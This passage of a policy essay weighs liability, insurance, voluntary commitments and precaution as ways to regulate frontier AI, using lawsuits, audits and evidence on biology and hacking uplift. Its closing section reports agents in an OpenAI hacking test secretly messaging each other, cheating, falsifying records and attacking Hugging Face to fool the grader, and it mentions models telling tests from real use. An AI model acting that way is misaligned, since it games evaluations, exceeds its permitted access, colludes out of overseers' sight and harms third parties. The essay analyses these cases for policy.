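Guerreiro and colleagues find another weakness in liability, which is that developers may think their products are safer than the rest of society does. This weakness would remain even if every developer could pay and every victim sued.

Their model has one developer, two periods and a population of identical households. Each person who uses the AI imposes an uncertain cost on every household. The developer bears the same cost as one household, but the cost to society is the total across all households and the developer. If there are 99 households and the product is worth $100 to each user, the developer will release it as long as each user's expected cost to each household is below $100. Release benefits society only if that cost is below $1, because 100 parties bear it, including the developer.

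A charge equal to the actual harm to the households corrects this if the developer and society agree about the risk, but fails if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose the firm in the earlier example could pay the full $1 trillion but believed the chance of disaster was 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. It would expect to pay $1 billion, and would release the model to earn $2 billion.

The government could instead tax the developer in advance, based on the harm that officials expect. To set the tax exactly right, officials would have to charge optimistic developers more, but they can't observe what a developer really believes, and developers would have a reason to fake pessimism. Without that information, the best simple tax can still lead to the right decision about the final release, but it generally leads to the wrong amount of testing.

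Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favor staged testing and approval. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the product widely or must test it on a limited number of users. It then uses the results to approve or withdraw the product. In their model this produces the best possible outcome because the limits apply whatever the developer believes. The regulator doesn't need to intervene when uncertainty about the harm is low enough.

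This approach has precedents. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, in which firms test new financial products on small groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since done something similar. Transport authorities have also used pilot programs for self-driving cars.

The model is a good argument for testing before wide release, but its assumptions favor the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues assume, without measuring it, that developers are more optimistic than society, and they judge the outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares. If developers were right and the public was too frightened, the same policy would keep useful products off the market.

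The model also assumes that a developer can reverse an early release and that harm grows with the number of users. Neither assumption fits the worst AI risks well. Nobody can recall an AI model once people have downloaded it, and a single user might be enough to start an epidemic. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before OpenAI had released the models. A rule based on staged testing would also have to make the tests safe.

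### Negligence, insurance and taxes

Under negligence law, a victim must show that a developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the developer pays even if it was careful. Florida used both theories, along with public nuisance, when it sued OpenAI in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states filed their own complaints in October, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

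The October suits allege that ChatGPT harmed children and gave adults dangerous medical advice (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). Harm to users is probably easier to prove than harm to third parties, because a chat log records what the chatbot told the user, while someone whose hospital lost power in a cyberattack has no such log to show a judge.

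Negligence can sometimes work better than strict liability against a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause. Under strict liability, the $300 million safety program in the earlier example would save the firm only $250 million, so the firm wouldn't pay for it. Under negligence, if courts regarded the program as reasonable care, a firm that adopted it would owe nothing after a disaster. It would avoid the whole $500 million expected loss, which makes the program worth buying.

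This works only if the company can predict what a court will call reasonable. A new technology may have few established practices to compare the company's conduct with, and the court will rule years after the company had to act. Safety regulation can help because a published standard gives both the company and the court criteria to apply.

In theory, insurance could solve much of the bankruptcy problem. A fair premium for the $1 trillion risk would be $5 billion, so a firm that had to buy full coverage would wait rather than spend $5 billion to earn $2 billion. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the model and offer a discount for better safeguards. But the firm wouldn't buy full coverage voluntarily, because its own exposure is only $0.5 billion. The government would have to require it, and that requirement would itself be a binding rule.

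Insurers would also probably not cover trillion-dollar AI disasters. They set prices using past losses, and there are none on this scale to use. They also rely on most customers not having an accident at once, but a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses for many customers on the same day. Insurance looks much more practical for smaller cyberattacks, which provide more claims to learn from.

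A tax collected before release would not depend on the firm staying solvent or on anyone suing. Shavell (2011) would still rely on liability as far as possible and use a tax only to make up for harms that escape lawsuits. The right amount would be hard to set. If officials knew that a release carried an expected loss of $5 billion, they could charge the firm that much, but they could also order it to delay the release.

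### Private certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes a voluntary system in which private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify that developers met a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over injury or damage) when customers misuse their models. Several certifiers could compete, each with its own methods, and the proposal includes safeguards against certifiers lowering their standards to attract developers.

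The proposal has advantages. Private certifiers might adapt faster than a government agency, and Ball would have them examine the whole company, including its research practices and internal models, instead of waiting for one model to cross a computing threshold. Protection from lawsuits can also benefit the public when fear of being sued would otherwise drive a valuable product, such as a vaccine, off the market.

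However, the reward for joining depends on how much liability the developer would otherwise face. In the worked example, protection from lawsuits is worth at most $0.5 billion to the firm. The firm might pay a few million dollars for certification, but it would refuse to join if the certifier required a delay that would lose it $2 billion. Developers would therefore have the least incentive to join when a delay was most important.

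It would also leave some victims with less legal recourse. If a customer of a certified developer used a model to attack a hospital, the hospital could sue the attacker, who might be abroad or penniless, but couldn't bring a tort claim against the developer over the customer's misuse. Ball's protection wouldn't obviously cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, where no customer was involved.

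### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards.

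The complaint also makes the externality argument that governments, businesses and members of the public "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost" of defending themselves against companies' unsafe experiments.

The suit shows that existing law can do a good deal without a special AI statute. California can sue without waiting for thousands of victims to hire lawyers. It is asking a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger, which could affect future tests as well as punish past ones. It is also seeking restitution, civil penalties and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

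The fines may be small, though. Xinhua reports that California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted each misled customer as a separate violation. Making OpenAI give up its profits is a stronger threat in principle, but it may be hard to work out how much it earned from inadequate supervision of a test.

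Another weakness of liability is that investigators can struggle to get information. The Attorney General's office served a subpoena on September 30, two months after the attack, and complains that OpenAI has mostly supplied public material and redacted messages. Investigators still don't have a full list of incidents. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report every loss of control promptly, but a law that did would give officials this information without a dispute over a subpoena.

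The state's deception claim also depends on OpenAI having made public claims about its safeguards, so lawsuits of this kind may encourage developers to promise less. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on what the company said, but the state would have to persuade a court to apply an old doctrine to a new kind of danger.

OpenAI says it takes the problem seriously, has strengthened its safeguards and has published detailed reports. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that California appeared to be singling the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. If that is true, it is a good reason for a rule that covers every lab. A court order against OpenAI wouldn't bind Google or Anthropic, and it would come only after OpenAI's agents had attacked someone.

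## Whether voluntary commitments are enough

OpenAI claims that every major AI lab has trouble containing its models. Labs could promise to do better without any legislation, and the leading American developers have all made such promises. Whether the public still needs more protection depends on whether companies can keep these promises while competing with each other, and on how well they have kept them so far.

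### The race argument

According to the race argument, competition pushes developers to cut safety work even when all of them would rather not. Suppose two firms share a market worth $10 billion, and taking proper care costs each firm $1 billion. If only one firm skips this care, it releases its models sooner and wins $8 billion of the market. But each careless firm risks an accident that would bring lawsuits and lost customers to the whole industry. The risk from each careless firm costs both firms an expected $2 billion each. The table gives expected profits in billions of dollars, with Firm A's first.

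| | Firm B takes care | Firm B cuts care |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A takes care** | 4, 4 | −1, 6 |
| **Firm A cuts care** | 6, −1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two AI firms each choose whether to take care over safety or cut back on it. If Firm B takes care, Firm A earns $6 billion by cutting back and $4 billion by taking care. If Firm B cuts back, Firm A earns $1 billion by cutting back and loses $1 billion by taking care. Firm B faces the same choice, so both cut back and earn $1 billion each instead of $4 billion. A promise to take care doesn't change these payoffs, but a fine of more than $2 billion for cutting back would make taking care more profitable whatever the other firm did.

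The argument fails if customers reward safety. Hospitals and banks, for example, might avoid a careless developer. If the only firm to cut care won less than $6 billion of the market, instead of $8 billion, both firms would do better by taking care.

The argument that voluntary commitments break down can also fail if the firms face each other repeatedly. Suppose each firm takes care until the other cuts its safety measures, and then cuts its own forever. A firm that cuts first gains $2 billion once and loses $3 billion in every later round, so cutting doesn't pay if there is always at least a 40 percent chance of another round.

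Frontier AI companies compete repeatedly, which can give them a reason to cooperate on safety. But this requires each company to notice when another cuts back on safety, and much safety work happens out of sight. Companies must also expect the competition to continue, and one that thinks the first lab with self-improving AI will win permanently may not.

Even if the firms escaped the race, the externality would remain, because the table counts only what an accident costs the two of them.

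### The record since 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models internally and externally before release, protect them from thieves and rogue employees, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. Eight more companies joined that September, according to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024.

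Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was just over 50 percent. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model without its safeguards. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

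The scores show that two years after the commitments, an outsider often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word. A zero doesn't prove that a company had poor security, because a company that had excellent security but never described it would also score zero. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

### Policies that companies can rewrite

Most leading developers have gone further than the 2023 commitments by writing detailed safety policies, and several have since revised them. OpenAI's April 2025 revision allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Even with these conditions, the policy makes one firm's carelessness a reason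 for another to take less care, as in the payoff table.

Anthropic made a similar retreat in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who says the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objects that Anthropic created a second, weaker framework with no binding provisions on models it uses internally, and that it said after a White House meeting in September that "you can't do safety from second place". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the policy changes for flexibility, but conceded that it could have handled some of the other matters better.

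OpenAI and Anthropic didn't break their promises by making these changes, because they had always been free to amend their policies. That freedom is a more basic weakness of voluntary commitments than dishonesty, since a company can follow every version of its policy and still end up promising much less than it did at the start. SB 53 requires large developers to explain such changes but doesn't prevent them.

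Companies also fail to maintain safeguards they still say they want. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons questions had been off for 11 months in 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). No rival forced Anthropic to leave the filters off. A legal duty might not have prevented the lapse either, though regular inspections could have caught it sooner.

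xAI's framework of August 2025 demonstrates how little a company can promise. For the risk of losing control of a model, its main numerical test for release was that the model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required xAI to follow its framework, but xAI still chooses the thresholds. Under a test like xAI's, a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. Making a thin promise enforceable doesn't make it any thicker.

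### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. These reviews are close to the best example of voluntary action, because Anthropic invited a critic to examine its reasoning and let the public read the result.

Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In its original review, METR (2026) wrote that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion.

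METR's October 2026 review covered misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

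The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

The finding about limited abilities matters most for the second premise. It suggests that the public wasn't in great danger from these models in July, which weakens the case for emergency measures. But Anthropic is trying to make its models more capable, which would remove the main source of safety that METR identified.

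By November METR had much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that models from mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold and decides whether a model has reached it. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons among the year's policy changes. These updates may not have weakened the thresholds, but no outside body had to approve them.

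Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, and even a careful public regulator would keep some of this material secret, but it wouldn't need the company's permission to see it.

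All of this concerns Anthropic, which is unusually willing to be reviewed, so it is poor evidence about developers that don't invite reviewers. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that company reporting was inconsistent.

### The White House pledge of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers frontier AI generally. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, which made commitments in 2023, did not sign.

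The accord calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
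3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. As written, the plan is more demanding than SB 53, which doesn't require an independent audit.

The checking depends heavily on the third layer. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance services, sees a "giant loophole" there and asks who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is a good one because an auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. The criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially.

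The accord imposes no penalty on a company that breaks the pledge. It isn't legally enforceable, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* notes, and it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police themselves. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump, when asked about misuse, named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would catch bad actors, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer deception.

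Other laws could still make the pledge partly enforceable. A company that falsely claimed to have an auditor might be sued for deceiving the public. If it wrote the audit into its SB 53 framework, California could penalize it for not carrying the audit out. But a company that announced it was dropping its audits and amended its framework to match would probably be safe from both.

The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both described it as a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets Sacks's remark as treating the job as finished. The accord leaves room for later laws. The Biden-Harris Administration also left room for them in 2023, when it promised in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading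 Artificial Intelligence Companies* to pursue bipartisan legislation, but three years later there is still no federal statute.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had ignored staff warnings about cybersecurity months before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. OpenAI had the highest score in Wang and colleagues' study, so a good record of public commitments evidently didn't guarantee that managers would listen to staff.

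### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Given the payoff table, a simple solution would be for the two firms to agree that both will take care, but US antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If two firms agree to delay their products, customers lose something they could otherwise have bought.

On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of development. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement, because each company may lawfully decide to slow down by itself, and several executives may hold the same opinion.

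A real agreement among companies to slow AI development would be harder to defend. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that companies can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, and AI companies might have to make almost exactly that argument. Courts are usually more tolerant of shared technical standards, so the regular meetings under the White House accord are probably easier to defend.

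Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work needn't wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

A statute avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that delays a release to obey the law hasn't made a deal with its rivals. This advantage over voluntary commitments isn't conclusive, since Congress could instead pass a waiver that lets companies negotiate a slowdown, although the waiver wouldn't require any of them to slow down.

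### The case for voluntary action

Voluntary action can be much faster than law. Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access 16 days after signing the accord, and it is working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The audits that Illinois requires by law won't start until 2028. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had helped make the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete, and the same could happen to a detailed statute. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation, although one that leaves questions unanswered.

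But companies can weaken a safeguard just as quickly. Anthropic could bring in METR within weeks because it didn't need anyone's permission, and it could drop its commitment to stop unilaterally for the same reason. A law can keep some of this flexibility by requiring an audit while allowing the methods to be updated.

Voluntary practice also gave legislators something to copy. Companies were publishing safety frameworks before California required them, and the 2023 promises included outside testing long before Illinois passed its audit law. Without these examples, lawmakers would have had to guess which duties were workable. Anthropic's disclosures about its own failures have been useful too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz describes several failures besides the missing bioweapon filters, including an episode in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

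This supports using voluntary action as a source of rules, but it is a weak reason to rely on voluntary action alone. The least willing companies may never adopt a practice that works at the most willing ones. Companies that spend money on safety can also gain from a law that makes their rivals do the same. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53, at a time when supporting regulation was politically risky, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.

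Amodei also argues that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. Anthropic's strategy is a "race to the top", in which a leading company raises expectations for everyone by showing that it can build AI responsibly. Amodei cites several costly choices, including strong biological safeguards, the delayed release of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices came at substantial cost but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The choices are evidence that the race doesn't determine everything a company does, but they don't show that rivals followed.

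Governments could also change the incentives without imposing a mandate. In the payoff table, a reward worth more than $2 billion to each careful firm would have the same effect as a fine of that size. The reward could be a government contract, a tax credit or cheaper insurance. Britain has used this approach in cybersecurity since 2014. Suppliers must hold a basic security certificate for some government contracts, but companies that don't want those contracts don't have to get one.

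Incentives suit precautions that are fairly cheap and easy to verify, such as hiring an auditor. They are less suited to persuading a company to hold back a model that could put it far ahead of its rivals, because the reward would have to exceed what the company expected to gain from releasing it. Taxpayers would then be paying some of the world's richest companies not to endanger the public, and a company could still refuse the money.

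## Acting before harm is proven

METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, and no frontier model has yet caused an epidemic or a trillion-dollar loss. A binding rule against such disasters would therefore require legislators to act without proof. They do this fairly often, as when they require tests on a new drug before anyone knows whether it is harmful. It is harder to say how much evidence is enough, and how much of a burden a rule may impose while the evidence is limited.

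### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a family of principles holding that lack of proof of harm is not a sufficient reason to put off protection. Its main versions differ in what they require:

- Weak: uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Governments adopted a version of this for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992.
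- Strong: nobody may go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until they have shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners issued in 1998, comes close to this by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.
- Catastrophe-only: special precautions apply when the worst outcome would be disastrous, even if it is unlikely or nobody can put a reliable number on it. Officials handle ordinary risks in the ordinary way.

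Cost-benefit analysis, the ordinary way to evaluate a rule, compares the rule's costs with the harm it would prevent. It weights each outcome by its probability, so it doesn't require proof of harm.

Suppose a new model would bring society $20 billion in benefits but might cause $1 trillion in damage. Officials' best estimate of the chance of that damage is 1 percent, though some experts say 0.1 percent and others 5 percent. Under a simple cost-benefit analysis, officials would use the best estimate, calculate an expected loss of $10 billion, and allow the release. Under the weak version, they couldn't ignore the danger just because experts disagree, but they could weigh it and still allow the release. Under the strong version, they would block the model until the developer proved it safe, even if the benefits were ten times as large. Under the catastrophe-only version, they might use the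 5 percent estimate, which raises the expected loss to $50 billion, and also block the model.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would limit the catastrophe-only version to cases where decision-makers lack reliable probabilities, have relatively little to gain from taking the risk, and could face an unacceptable outcome. Frontier AI plausibly meets the conditions about probabilities and outcomes. Whether it meets the condition about gains is doubtful, because a model that helped to cure a common cancer would bring a large benefit.

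### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out every option, including regulation, because rules carry risks of their own. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. A law requiring such limits would keep the model away from criminals, but also from the technicians at a small hospital, who might have used it to find a flaw before attackers did. The strong version would forbid both releasing the model, because somebody may misuse it, and withholding it, because the hospital may stay open to attack.

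Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some dangers more than others. A new technology may frighten them more than the familiar harms it would reduce.

One reply is that the strong version of the precautionary principle only determines who has to produce the evidence. Drug regulators put that burden on manufacturers without contradicting themselves. This reading makes the strong version usable, but patients may still die waiting for a drug that turns out to be safe.

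The philosopher Daniel Steel has a better answer. He argues that a version of the precautionary principle can't recommend a precaution that the same version would forbid. If restricting a model would leave hospitals in as much danger as releasing it, the restriction fails this consistency test. But officials then have to compare the two dangers, which brings them much closer to cost-benefit analysis.

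Defenders of precaution can also point out that some mistakes are easier to undo, since a government can lift a delay but can't recall a pathogen. Sunstein accepts much of this argument and has defended special precautions against catastrophic risks.

The objection refutes the strong version taken literally, and it also applies to some opponents of AI rules. Someone who says governments shouldn't regulate until they can prove that a rule won't hold back innovation is applying the strong version to regulation.

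### The break-even test

If a disaster has an annual probability *p* and would cause harm *H*, the expected harm is *p* × *H* a year. A rule that prevents a share *r* of that harm saves *p* × *H* × *r*. It is worth its annual cost *C* when

*p* × *H* × *r* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*H* × *r*).

A rule that costs $1 billion a year and prevents 10 percent of a $1 trillion harm, or $100 billion, saves more than it costs on average if the annual probability of the harm is above 1 percent. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so $1 trillion is equivalent to about 75,000 deaths.

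The table changes these guesses.

| Annual cost | Harm | Share prevented | Annual probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 10% | 1% |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 1% | 10% |
| $1 billion | $1 trillion | 50% | 0.2% |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | 10% | 10% |
| $1 billion | $10 trillion | 10% | 0.1% |
| $50 million | $1 trillion | 10% | 0.05% |
| $20 billion | $1 trillion | 10% | 20% |

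The probability of disaster at which a $1 billion rule breaks even depends on guesses about the size of the harm and the share the rule would prevent, and differences in those guesses multiply. If the harm is $10 trillion and the rule prevents half of it, the probability needed falls to 0.02 percent. If the harm is $100 billion and the rule prevents 1 percent of it, the disaster would have to be certain every year for the rule to break even. Two honest analysts can therefore arrive at break-even probabilities that differ by a factor of 5,000 for the same rule.

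*r* may be the worst-measured number, though people argue most about *p*. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, found only limited evidence on how well AI risk management works in practice. A rule also does less if dangerous abilities soon become available elsewhere. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models, which anyone can download, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Holding back a closed model might therefore provide only months of protection.

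The test is also unhelpful at the extremes. If *H* includes human extinction and everyone who would have lived afterward, almost any rule passes. At the other end, SB 53 counts $1 billion in damage from one incident as catastrophic. A rule that cost $1 billion a year and prevented a tenth of such incidents would break even only if ten would otherwise happen each year. If the rule cost $10 million a year, one every ten years would be enough.

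### Why cheap rules that produce information do well

A low-cost rule passes the test more easily, as the $50 million row in the table shows. Rules that produce information can also help officials decide whether a more expensive rule is justified.

Suppose officials are considering a strict rule that would cost $10 billion a year and prevent half of a $1 trillion harm. The rule breaks even if the annual probability of the harm is 2 percent. Officials think the probability is either 0.1 percent or 5 percent, with no reason to favor either. The rule leaves society $15 billion a year better off on average if the probability is 5 percent, and $9.5 billion a year worse off if it is 0.1 percent. Adopting the rule without knowing which probability is correct therefore gives an average gain of $2.75 billion a year.

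If the officials could find out before deciding, they would adopt the rule only in the dangerous case, for an average gain of $7.5 billion a year. The knowledge is worth $4.75 billion a year, the difference between that gain and what they could expect if they decided without it. A $50 million reporting rule would pay for itself if it had just over a 1 percent chance of settling the question, even if it never directly prevented an accident.

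This argument holds only if the reports arrive before the disaster, could change the officials' minds, and are accurate. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a developer could honestly report a reassuring result that was wrong.

### Help with biological weapons

Frontier models do very well on written biology tests, but it is less clear how much they help people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks modeled on the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless kind used in gene therapy.

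Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The assessors didn't know which group each participant was in.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

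The rest of the results are less reassuring. People with AI succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks, and more of them completed each tracked step in 21 of 22 cases. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

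The break-even test should count only the danger that AI adds. Suppose the annual chance that a novice causes a $1 trillion epidemic is 0.5 percent without AI, and that AI multiplies it by the ratio from the trial. If the ratio is 1.42, AI adds $2.1 billion a year in expected harm, and a $1 billion rule would have to prevent almost half of it to break even. If the ratio is 2.62, AI adds $8.1 billion, and the rule would have to prevent only an eighth. If the ratio is 0.74, AI adds no harm for the rule to prevent. The 0.5 percent is invented, and success in a student laboratory is very different from carrying out an attack, but the calculation shows how much the uncertainty in even a careful trial can affect the result.

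The trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists. It isn't much evidence about the models of December 2026, and it didn't test whether AI helps people who already have laboratory training. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect on completion. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. The trial suggests that these developers were being cautious rather than responding to a demonstrated danger.

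### Hacking ability

The evidence on hacking is stronger, although part of Anthropic's claim about Mythos is hard to confirm. Anthropic said the model was much better at both finding and exploiting software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence for the two claims separately.

Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index of how well AI models exploit known flaws. It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

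It is unclear how much Mythos helps find software flaws in practice. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organizations rose to 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already examined.

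None of this establishes how much damage the model could do. Quinn, a journalist at the technology site Digit, reported that the British tests couldn't show whether Mythos could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. Skeptics noted that GPT-5.5 had been released without a cyber catastrophe. Epoch nonetheless concluded that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, software makers would probably have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

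Many of the known benefits so far have gone to defenders, so a rule that restricts access could prevent repairs as well as attacks. This makes *r* unusually hard to estimate for such a rule. It would be easier to estimate for a rule that requires developers to give defenders early access.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a developer losing control of its agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from six days of work at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Both organizations are AI safety groups.

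OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave each other messages. Between 30 and 40 percent of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the permitted method, and many of the agents assigned to those programs began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents joined the exchange and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group.

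About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was graded so they could fool the grader, rather than to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the others. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 percent of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined, all in what looked like small trials of the method.

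Treating this as a small version of an AI takeover would be a mistake. The agents were trying to pass a test, and about 95 percent of them ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. For the test, OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards against hacking. Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for AI that operates outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, but activity in this case fell sharply as the agents' runs ended.

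But anyone who had thought such an attack very unlikely should now raise their estimate of *p*, although nobody can say by how much. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote, using evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control in that sense. Seven months after that cutoff, hundreds of agents cooperated for days to attack an outside company without anyone telling them to.

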